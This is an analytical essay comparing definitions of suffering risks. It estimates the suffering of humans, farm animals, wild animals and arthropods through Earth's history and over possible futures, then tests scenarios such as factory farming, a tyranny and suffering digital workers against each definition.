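An average year surely contains more suffering for some creatures than for others, so a total in being-years does not track total suffering. Animal Charity Evaluators says in *Why Wild Animals?* that it would not divide resources by numbers alone, because species differ in how sentient they are and how much they endure. The sums here are therefore illustrative and count only time lived, and estimating suffering from them would require a weight for each kind of animal.

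### People and farm animals

The usual estimate of how many humans have ever been born is about 117 billion, counting from 190,000 BCE. It comes from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*

PRB's assumed birth rates can be used to convert births into being-years. If a population has 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, each birth corresponds to 1,000/80 = 12.5 years of life. PRB uses that rate up to the year 1, so its 55 billion births until then represent about 690 billion being-years. Birth rates were lower afterwards, so each birth corresponds to more years. Repeating the division for each later period brings the total to about 2.1 trillion being-years. This low average of 18 years per person born is consistent with PRB's estimate that life expectancy at birth was about ten years for most of human history.

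PRB's count of 117 billion people may be too low. PRB admits that its assumption of steady growth could understate the early population, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls the figure "far too small". Even a tenfold error would be minor compared with the differences that arise when animals are included.

Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives 24 billion land animals on farms at any one time. If that many had been alive throughout the period from 1970 to 2020, they would have lived 1.2 trillion being-years, a little over half the human total. This overstates the true figure.

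DiGiovanni remarks that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all historical suffering on Earth. This is easy to believe if only humans and farm animals count, but not if wild animals are included. Reducing Suffering's *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering* assumes that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds and that a farm animal suffers about twice as much per year as a wild one. On those figures, fifty years of farming caused about as much suffering as wild mammals and birds experience in five years, and they have existed for many millions of years.

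### Wild vertebrates and arthropods

Most vertebrates are fish. Reducing Suffering estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ "or more" fish are alive at a time, compared with 10¹¹ to 10¹² mammals, 1 to 4 × 10¹¹ birds, and 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ each of reptiles and amphibians. The page describes these as amateur estimates. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that there are about 10¹⁵ wild animals, apparently excluding insects, and *What's alive right now*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives 10¹⁵ for fish alone. So 10¹⁵ is a reasonable round number for wild vertebrates, though it could be a hundred times too high.

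Arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans, are far more numerous. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg et al., 2023) combined thousands of measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that the soil holds 10¹⁹ arthropods, to within a factor of two. More than 95 per cent are mites and springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects). Arthropods above ground add little to this total, but those in the sea have about ten times the biomass of those on land, so 10¹⁹ is an underestimate for the whole group.

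This calculation assumes that vertebrates and arthropods have both existed for 500 million years, always in today's numbers. The assumption of constant numbers is crude. *Variations in climate habitability parameters and their effect on Earth's biosphere* reconstructs how biomass changed over roughly this period and finds that it rose and fell with atmospheric oxygen. When Live Science asked David Jablonski of the University of Chicago how many animals have ever existed, he called it "a difficult question".

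| Who counts | Alive at a time | Period | H in being-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 billion now, far fewer for most of the period | since 190,000 BCE | 2 × 10¹² |
| All vertebrates | 10¹⁵ | 500 million years | 5 × 10²³ |
| Arthropods too | 10¹⁹ | 500 million years | 5 × 10²⁷ |

Going from humans to all vertebrates raises H by eleven orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and including arthropods raises it by four more. A benchmark based on human history alone is therefore more than a thousand trillion times smaller than one that includes arthropods such as mites. Reducing Suffering estimates that there are 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, and counting them fully would add another one to three orders of magnitude.

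The numbers for a single species also depend on when a life starts to count. *Extreme uncertainty in wild animal welfare*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that in most species eggs vastly outnumber larvae, and larvae vastly outnumber adults. Many fish produce so many young that the total rivals the number of insects, but nearly all of the young die within days. Counting in being-years reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If a fish lays a million eggs a year and every larva lives for three days, the larvae live about 8,200 being-years for each year of the parent's life. Counting larvae fully could therefore bring the vertebrate total close to the arthropod total, at least if most fish were that fertile.

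### Giving small animals less weight

Few people would count a year of a mite's life as equal to a year of a person's. The weights below therefore count a year of human life as 1 and a year of an animal's life as some smaller amount. They are not based on evidence and only show how much the total changes when the weights do.

| Weight of a vertebrate's year | Weight of an arthropod's year | H in human-equivalent years | Where most of it comes from |
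|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ | arthropods |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 5 × 10²⁴ | arthropods |
| 0.01 | one millionth | 10²² | half from each |
| 0.001 | one billionth | 5 × 10²⁰ | vertebrates |

H falls by a factor of ten million between the first row and the last, but even in the last row it is more than 200 million times its value when only humans count. With arthropods excluded, humans would make up half of H only if a year of a fish's life mattered about as much as an eighth of a millisecond of a person's. In practice, getting H anywhere near the human-only figure requires giving wild animals no weight at all.

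Many people are unsure whether arthropods such as mites feel anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that arthropods count as much as vertebrates and a 99 per cent chance that they don't count. If they weight each possibility by its probability, arthropods contribute 5 × 10²⁵ being-years to their expected H, a hundred times as much as vertebrates, so a hypothesis they consider unlikely accounts for nearly all of the expected past suffering.

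### Do 10²⁵ unhappy beings vastly exceed the past?

The Center on Long-Term Risk used an example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings to illustrate its newer definition, but the example is also a good test of the older one. The Center gives no lifespan, so the table shows S divided by H for several lifespans, with every animal at full weight. Each being's year counts as 1 and is assumed to contain as much suffering as an average year in H. This assumption probably understates S, since the beings are unhappy and many of the creatures in H presumably were not, or not all the time.

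| Lifespan of the 10²⁵ beings | Humans only | All vertebrates | Arthropods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 × 10¹² | 20 | 0.002 |
| 70 years | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,400 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 200,000 | 20 |

If "vastly" means a hundredfold, the beings pass the humans-only test even if they exist for less than a thousandth of a second. They pass the vertebrate test if they live for at least five years. If arthropods count at full weight, the beings would need to live for 50,000 years, which would be absurd for biological creatures but perhaps not for minds running on computers. On that count, if they lived for an ordinary human lifespan, their suffering would equal about a seventh of Earth's past suffering.

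This last result changes easily with the weights given to animals. If a vertebrate's year counts for a hundredth of a human's and an arthropod's for a millionth, H is 10²², and the total for the beings, at 70 years each, is 70,000 times larger. So the Center's case is an s-risk on the Earth-history definition for nearly everyone. The exceptions are people who give mites and springtails substantial weight. If everything else has full weight and the beings live for 70 years, the case meets the threshold only when an arthropod's year counts for less than about a seven-hundredth of a human's.

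### How many lives the future could hold

More figures have been published for the future, but they mostly estimate what could exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses for each century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It assumes that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. The number is much larger for simulated people. The paper estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ simulated minds per star and 10³⁸ in all.

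Bostrom meant these as lower bounds on what is possible. He explained in a footnote that he didn't consider larger regions because we can be less sure that aliens won't have settled parts of them before we arrive. His later estimates reach 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ digital ones over the whole future. According to *How big is the cosmic endowment*, the biological figure assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet people could live on, and that each of these planets has a billion inhabitants for a billion years.

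Newberry (2021) thought no one had yet seriously tried to estimate the expected number of future lives, as opposed to the possible number. His report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that an Earth-bound future would hold about 10¹⁴ lives, a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far. He multiplied 11 billion lives per century, the level at which the United Nations expects population to settle, by a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species.

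For the Solar System, he replaced Earth's sunlight with the Sun's whole output, which is about two billion times as much, and replaced the million years with an average of 2.5 billion years. For digital minds, he assumed that each would need 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1 per cent of the available light would go to them.

| Limit of settlement | Biological lives | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
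| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Everything we could reach | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ expected lives, which is difficult to reconcile with his own table. The table gives 10⁴⁵ lives for a Milky Way full of digital minds, so an average of 10³⁰ requires that outcome to have a probability of at most 1 in 10¹⁵. Yet he says it would be overconfident to believe that humanity will never leave the Solar System. The report's worked example for a sceptic has a similar problem. The sceptic assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, no chance of going further, and a trillionth of all resources going to digital minds. Newberry reports an expectation of 10²⁸, but those inputs give about 10²³.

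Greaves and MacAskill (*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, 2021) used Newberry's scenarios to argue that effects on the far future matter most when we decide what to do. They believe any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, and probably much higher. To avoid relying on speculative scenarios, they also tried 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and 10¹⁴, which corresponds to no chance of leaving Earth. Their lowest figure is sixteen orders of magnitude below Newberry's expected number, about the same as the gap between a human-only H and one that includes mites.

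### From lives to expected suffering

Estimating F requires the size of each future, its probability, how much suffering a typical life in it contains, and how much of that suffering we might be able to influence. The probabilities add the most uncertainty, because the average depends far more on large futures than on likely ones.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the asymmetry. A 50 per cent chance that nobody will live after us halves the expected number of future people. But if you expect 10 billion people a century for a million years, and then decide there is a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years, the expected number goes up a hundredfold. For the same reason, a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, however the rest of the probability is divided among smaller futures.

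An example with made-up inputs can add suffering to Newberry's scenarios. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that humanity will never leave Earth. They might also think that a spacefaring civilisation would be much kinder, with one life in a million being miserable, compared with one in ten in an Earth-bound civilisation.

| Future | Lives | Probability | Share miserable | Expected miserable lives |
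|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 99% | 1 in 10 | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 1% | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 10³⁰ |

Nearly all of F comes from the last row, which this person considers almost impossible. If they change its probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion, F drops a thousandfold, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish those two probabilities. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings amount to a hundred-thousandth of F. Without the last row, F would be about 10¹⁹, and the same beings would amount to a million times F. This is possible only if the chance of their existing is below one in a million, since F includes them too. Any change in our credences can similarly change whether an event counts as an s-risk, although the event itself is the same.

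The Doomsday Argument, which is contested, would make the expected size of the future far smaller. According to this argument, if everyone who will ever live were lined up by date of birth, each of us should be surprised to be near the very front. In one precise version, the total number of people will exceed x times the number so far with probability 1/x. A future ten times as large is then ten times less likely, so each further power of ten adds the same amount to the average. If the total can't exceed 10⁵⁴, the average is only about a hundred times the number of people so far, or roughly 10¹³.

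Newberry replies that with no upper limit the average would be infinite, so the argument doesn't show that the future is small in expectation. He also notes that the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for a larger population, cancels the effect exactly. He calls the field unsettled. If so, the seventeen orders of magnitude between an expected 10¹³ lives and his own estimate of 10³⁰ depend on an open question about how to reason from one's own existence.

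### Biology, moral weights and forecasts

F also depends on which animals count, which is uncertain. Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents", so his Earth-bound scenario leaves out wildlife. A steady population of 11 billion people would live about 10¹⁶ being-years over a million years. In that time, wild vertebrates at today's numbers would live 10²¹, and land arthropods 10²⁵. Some of this wild-animal life is presumably action-relevant, since people already change how many wild animals there are. Reducing Suffering supposes, conservatively, that humanity has cut wild vertebrate populations by about 10 per cent. For an Earth-bound future, F can therefore depend more on which animals are counted than on how long humanity is assumed to last.

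F must also include weights for minds that don't exist yet. Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow consciousness in a computer, and that such beings could plausibly matter as much as we do. Anyone less sure would include the probability that digital minds can suffer. As with mites, even a small probability keeps most of their numbers in the average.

Weights matter less when the future contains the same kinds of creature as the past. On a copy of Earth, the suffering per year and the suffering in H both include mites at the same weight, so the weight cancels. It takes about 500 million planet-years to match H whether mites count fully or not at all, provided that fish and other wild vertebrates count for something. If only humans count, a few centuries are enough. The weights don't cancel for digital minds, so comparing S with H requires deciding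 how a simulated mind compares with a springtail.

Better fieldwork can reduce the biological uncertainty in H. Rosenberg and colleagues report that their earlier estimate of the total mass of land arthropods was uncertain by a factor of fifteen, while their new one ranges from 100 to 500 million tonnes. The moral weights may never be settled, but two people who agree on them should get values of H within a factor of about a hundred of each other, with most of the difference due to uncertainty about fish. Their values of F could still differ by sixteen orders of magnitude if one thinks humanity has no chance of leaving Earth and the other accepts Newberry's 10³⁰.

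## Which scenarios qualify under each definition

People who disagree about H and F can still compare the definitions by applying the same numbers to the same cases. The numbers here are only illustrative and fall within the ranges already given.

The unit is a miserable year, meaning a year of a human or digital life that is worse than no life. An average year of a wild vertebrate's life counts as a hundredth of a unit. A year of a farm animal's life counts as a fiftieth, because Reducing Suffering assumes that farm animals suffer about twice as much per year as wild ones.

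| Quantity | Assumed value | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ wild vertebrates for 500 million years, no arthropods |
| F | 10²⁸ | about half from the digital workers described below |
| Size of the future | 5 × 10³³ person-years | 10²⁵ people at a time for 500 million years |
| Exchange rate | 10 | ten happy years outweigh one miserable year |
| "Vastly exceeding" | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 times H |
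| "Significant" | 10²⁷ | 10 per cent of F |
| "Large share" | 10 per cent | of all person-years in the future |
| Joint test | both conditions | more than H, and at least 10 per cent of F |

The population of 10²⁵ is Newberry's figure for the number of biological lives the Milky Way could support per century. It looks like a slip, because he says he multiplied the Solar System's 20 quintillion by the number of stars, which is at least 100 billion, and that gives about 10³⁰. The lower figure still suits a cautious baseline, as does the duration, which is a five-thousandth of the 2.5 trillion years he expects a galactic civilisation to last. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists often ignore background risk and population dynamics when they calculate the value of preventing a catastrophe. A civilisation that keeps facing other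 dangers may not last trillions of years, and its population may not grow to fill the space available.

F has to be consistent with the probabilities of the scenarios. In the baseline, the digital workers scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance and the spread of wild animals has a 1 in 100 chance, and nearly half of F comes from other sources. The expected-suffering test compares S with F, the reading that best fits the published wording.

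### Factory farming for a thousand years

Farms hold about 24 billion land animals at any one time. If that number stayed the same for 1,000 years, the animals would live a total of 2.4 × 10¹³ years, and S would be about 5 × 10¹¹ units. This S is a ten-billionth of H and a far smaller fraction of F, so factory farming fails all five tests. Counting a farm animal's year as much as a miserable person's would multiply S by fifty, but factory farming would still fail all five.

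The scenario also assumes that farming would otherwise stop now. DiGiovanni thinks that meat, milk and eggs grown from cells may eliminate the demand for animal products. If that happened within a century anyway, a policy that kept farms open for the full thousand years would cause only nine-tenths of the total.

A bigger complication is that S is a net amount, so the suffering that farmland prevents by displacing wild animals is subtracted. Suppose that without farms there would be 50 billion more wild mammals and birds, a tenth of Reducing Suffering's estimate of the present number. Those animals would suffer 5 × 10⁸ units a year, and the farms cause 4.8 × 10⁸. Farming would then leave total suffering almost unchanged, even though the farm animals are no better off.

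The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that mass suffering is not new and that only suffering on a greater scale would be. Farming would need far more room than Earth has to grow to that scale. The number of land animals killed for meat rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020. If the number alive kept growing at that rate, their total suffering would reach 1,000 times H in about 860 years, but by then there would be roughly 20 billion farm animals on every square metre of the Earth's surface, including the oceans.

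### A tyranny that ends in extinction

In the second scenario, a regime rules ten billion people for 1,000 years and then humanity dies out. Every subject's life is worse than no life. This is a strong assumption, since most people living under dictators today would presumably rather be alive. DiGiovanni describes the kind of ruler this would require. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and eager for power. A ruler might also use disproportionate punishments to display power.

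The tyranny's S is 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 10¹³ units, or two billionths of H. Even if H included only humans and every year of past human life had been miserable, S would be only five times H, far short of 1,000 times. To reach 1,000 times the baseline H, the tyranny would have to last 500 trillion years.

Under the expected-suffering test, the tyranny's 10¹³ units of suffering are a negligible fraction of F. The scenario also ends in extinction, which prevents whatever our descendants would have suffered. If they would have suffered 10²⁸ units in expectation, the tyranny and the extinction together lower expected suffering by almost that amount, so S is negative.

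Treating the extinction as a separate event would avoid the negative number. This seems reasonable if an asteroid happened to strike after the regime collapsed, but artificial if the regime made extinction inevitable, for example by destroying the technology that people needed to survive. Either way, the tyranny fails the expected-suffering test and the joint test.

The regime easily meets the other two definitions. Suffering makes up the whole human future, and immediate, painless extinction would have been better at any exchange rate between happiness and suffering. The wild animals that outlive humanity don't count, because no intelligent life would be left to influence what happens to them. The regime would still qualify if only a tenth of its subjects were miserable and the rest were happy. Suffering would then be exactly 10 per cent of the future, and there would be nine happy people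 for each miserable one, fewer than the ten that the exchange rate requires.

### Wild animals on a million planets

Tomasik (2014) mentions that humans could bring animals to other planets either by making a planet such as Mars habitable and sending plants and animals there, or by scattering microbes through space in the hope that some would land on suitable planets and evolve. DiGiovanni imagines settlers who do this and don't protect the resulting animals from predation or disease, so that each planet has, on average, as much suffering as in Earth's evolutionary history. The Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, so a million planets would be a small fraction of them.

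If each planet repeats H, a million planets add a million times H, or 5 × 10²⁷ units. Starting the planets with animals rather than microbes changes only the timing. Planets that received animals in present-day numbers would together match H after 500 years and pass the threshold after 500,000 years. Planets that received only microbes might need billions of years to produce any animals.

The scenario therefore exceeds the Earth-history threshold by a factor of a thousand. S is also half of F, which is enough for the expected-suffering test and the joint test, but this comparison does not account for the scenario's probability. At a 1 in 100 chance, the scenario contributes only about half a per cent of F, so it would fail both of those tests if "significant" referred to its share of expected suffering.

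Even 1 in 100 may be too high. Tomasik notes that making a planet habitable probably takes at least thousands of years. He expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most, and digital minds don't need habitable planets. DiGiovanni agrees that there may be little incentive to create biological life in the long run. But someone who values undisturbed nature for its own sake would not accept computers as a substitute for it.

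Wild animal suffering on a million planets hardly affects the future-size and net-value tests. It amounts to about a millionth of the happiness in a future with 5 × 10³³ happy person-years, so only someone who gives suffering more than a million times the weight of happiness would call that future bad. If the million planets made up the whole future, the results of both tests would depend on how much good there is in a wild animal's life.

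### Digital workers in a happy galaxy

In the last scenario, 1 per cent of the galaxy's population are digital minds who suffer while doing the work the civilisation depends on. DiGiovanni compares such workers to slaves, whose owners mostly didn't aim to make them suffer but gave their suffering no moral weight. Nobody knows how hard it would be to design minds that do the same work with little or no suffering. The scenario is unlikely if this turns out to be easy, but if it is hard, the people in charge may not make the effort.

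At any moment there are 10²³ workers, who together endure 5 × 10³¹ miserable years over 500 million years. S is ten billion times H and 5,000 times F. F already includes a 1 in 10,000 chance of this scenario, so S could not exceed F by that much if the scenario were much more likely. The scenario passes the Earth-history, expected-suffering and joint tests, and it would pass the Earth-history test even if "vastly" meant a million times H instead of a thousand.

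Far fewer workers would be enough. One miserable person in five million would bring S to a tenth of F, and one in a billion would bring it to 1,000 times H. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly warns that using even a small portion of a galaxy's resources for purposes that involve suffering would cause enormous harm.

But the workers fail the other two tests. They make up 1 per cent of the future population, below the 10 per cent cutoff, and there are 99 happy people for each of them.

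### The whole of a small future or a sliver of a vast one

On each of the five tests, either the tyranny or the workers scenario qualifies as a suffering risk, but not both. The workers scenario contains five billion billion times as much misery as the tyranny, although the tyranny contains nothing but misery.

Someone who had to be born at random into one of these futures would choose the galaxy, where the chance of a miserable life is 1 in 100, over the tyranny, where it is certain. The future-size and net-value definitions fit that choice. The Earth-history and expected-suffering definitions fit the choice of someone who could spare the victims in only one future and wanted to spare as many as possible, and who would therefore spare the galaxy's workers.

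People who find the second choice cold may be thinking about the extinction as well as the misery. Preventing the tyranny might also save everything humanity could have gone on to do. That is a good reason to prevent it, but it supports calling the tyranny an existential risk, which it is on Bostrom's definition whether or not it is also an s-risk. To isolate the suffering, suppose humanity would have died out painlessly at the same time anyway. The tyranny would then mean a thousand years of misery for ten billion people, which is terrible but still very small compared with the suffering of the galaxy's workers.

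A 10 per cent cutoff also seems too high, because it would exclude a galaxy in which 1 per cent of people were workers with lives worse than death. In a country of 60 million, 1 per cent is 600,000 people. If a government kept that many people in such lives to do the nation's work, people would call it an atrocity regardless of the proportion. Lowering the cutoff to 1 per cent would barely include this galaxy, and would still exclude one where 1 person in 200 was such a worker.

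The tyranny falls outside the other group only because it is too small. If the same regime ruled the galaxy's 10²⁵ people, their suffering would exceed 1,000 times H after six months and reach a tenth of F after a century, so the tyranny would pass every test.

### The verdicts side by side

The remaining rows use cases from earlier sections. The duplicate Earths are a billion planets that last as long as the baseline future. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings each live for 70 years. The last two cases use the baseline population, and a mildly unhappy year counts as a tenth of a miserable one.

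| Scenario | S | Earth-history | Expected-suffering | Future-size | Net-value | Joint | Why a verdict is contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming, 1,000 years | 5 × 10¹¹ | no | no | no | no | no | |
| Tyranny, then extinction | 10¹³ | no | no | yes | yes | no | Both passes disappear if the definitions include a minimum size. |
| Wild animals on a million planets | 5 × 10²⁷ | yes | yes | no | no | yes | It is half of F if it happens, but contributes only 0.5 per cent of F. |
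| Digital workers, 1 per cent | 5 × 10³¹ | yes | yes | no | no | yes | Net value becomes negative at exchange rates above 99. |
| A billion duplicate Earths | 5 × 10³⁰ | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | yes | It depends how good or bad life on Earth is now, wild animals included. |
| 10²⁵ unhappy, 10³⁵ happy | 7 × 10²⁶ | yes | no | no | no | no | S is 7 per cent of F, just under the cutoff. |
| One quarter suffering | 1.25 × 10³³ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Net value is negative only at exchange rates above 3. |
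| Mild unhappiness everywhere | 5 × 10³² | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | It fails everything if the suffering must be severe. |

The Center's example narrowly fails the Center's own definition. It would barely pass if the unhappy beings lived for 100 years instead of 70. When F is a guess, a borderline result like this is unreliable.

The factor chosen for "vastly" matters much less. Farming and the tyranny come to a few billionths of H at most, while the smallest S among the other six is 140,000 times H, so any factor from one to 100,000 would give the same verdicts. Choosing ten times rather than a thousand would change the verdict only for a scenario between those sizes, and nobody has proposed one.

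### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and adjusts whatever else must change with it.

| Change | Verdicts that become "yes" | Verdicts that become "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Arthropods count as much as vertebrates | wild animals on future-size, by head count only | 10²⁵ unhappy on Earth-history |
| Nobody leaves Earth | none for certain | every case on Earth-history and joint |
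| F is a hundred times larger | none | wild animals on expected-suffering and joint |
| Exchange rate of 1 | none | one quarter suffering on net-value |
| Exchange rate of 100 | digital workers on net-value | none |

Factory farming fails every test in every row. As long as people can leave Earth, the digital workers keep their three passes, and the quarter-suffering future loses only one of its five. The tyranny keeps its two passes in every row, including the one where nobody leaves Earth. None of the four worked scenarios ever passes all five tests.

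If an insect's or a mite's year also counts as a hundredth of a unit, H rises ten-thousandfold to 5 × 10²⁵, and the threshold rises with it. The seeded planets have arthropods too, so their S is still a million times H. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings now account for only 14 times as much suffering as Earth's past, so they no longer qualify.

The seeded planets would hold about 10²⁵ arthropods at a time, as many as there would be people in the galaxy. Small wild animals would make up half the future by head count, but their suffering would be only about 1 per cent of it when weighted by units.

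F also changes. A 1 in 100 chance of the seeded planets now contributes 5 × 10²⁹ units, about 98 per cent of the new F. The digital workers' share of F falls from half to about 1 per cent, although nothing about the workers has changed. If "significant" means a large share of expected suffering, assuming that mites can suffer makes the wild animals the s-risk instead of the workers.

**An Earth-bound future.** If nobody settles space, the cases with a million planets and a happy galaxy are impossible, and only smaller versions could occur. Newberry estimates that Earth could support about 140 trillion digital minds on 1 per cent of its sunlight. Even if all of them suffered for a million years, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁰ units, about a thirty-sixth of H. Under the Earth-history definition, an s-risk therefore requires either space settlement or suffering that lasts an extremely long time.

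The expected-suffering definition has no such limit, because F shrinks too. If 1 per cent of those digital minds suffered, S would be 1.4 × 10¹⁸ units. Earth's wild vertebrates would suffer about 10¹⁹ units over the same million years. The digital minds' suffering would therefore be about 14 per cent of F if F includes wild animals, and over a thousand times F if F includes only people and a tenth of them are miserable. The scenario meets the expected-suffering definition in both cases, but it fails the joint test because the total suffering is far below H.

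The tyranny comes closer to qualifying under the expected-suffering test than under any other definition. Its 10¹³ units are 1 per cent of a human-only F of 10¹⁵. If only one future person in a thousand were miserable, F would be about 10¹³ and the tyranny would pass, as long as the extinction is counted separately.

F would rise a hundredfold if someone put the chance of the digital workers at 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000. The wild animals' S would then be half a per cent of F instead of half, and they would fail both tests that use F, although they are as likely and as numerous as before. The workers would still pass, at about 50 times F. F would rise far more if the galaxy held 10³⁴ digital minds, as Newberry's table allows, and 1 per cent of them suffered. The workers' S would be a billion times larger, and even at the original 1 in 10,000 chance, F would be more than a hundred million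 times larger.

At an exchange rate of one to one, where suffering counts as much as happiness, the quarter-suffering future is good overall, and a classical utilitarian would prefer it to extinction. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the galaxy with digital workers is slightly worse than nothing. At 20,000 times, the workers' suffering outweighs the happiness in that galaxy by about 200 to 1, but the galaxy with a million planets of wild animals is still good overall by a wide margin.

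The tyranny is worse than extinction at every exchange rate between happiness and suffering, because it contains no happiness. At the other extreme, some people think that no amount of happiness makes up for agony. For them, all of these futures are worse than extinction if the suffering in them is severe, including the one with a thousand years of factory farming, and so is almost any other likely future.
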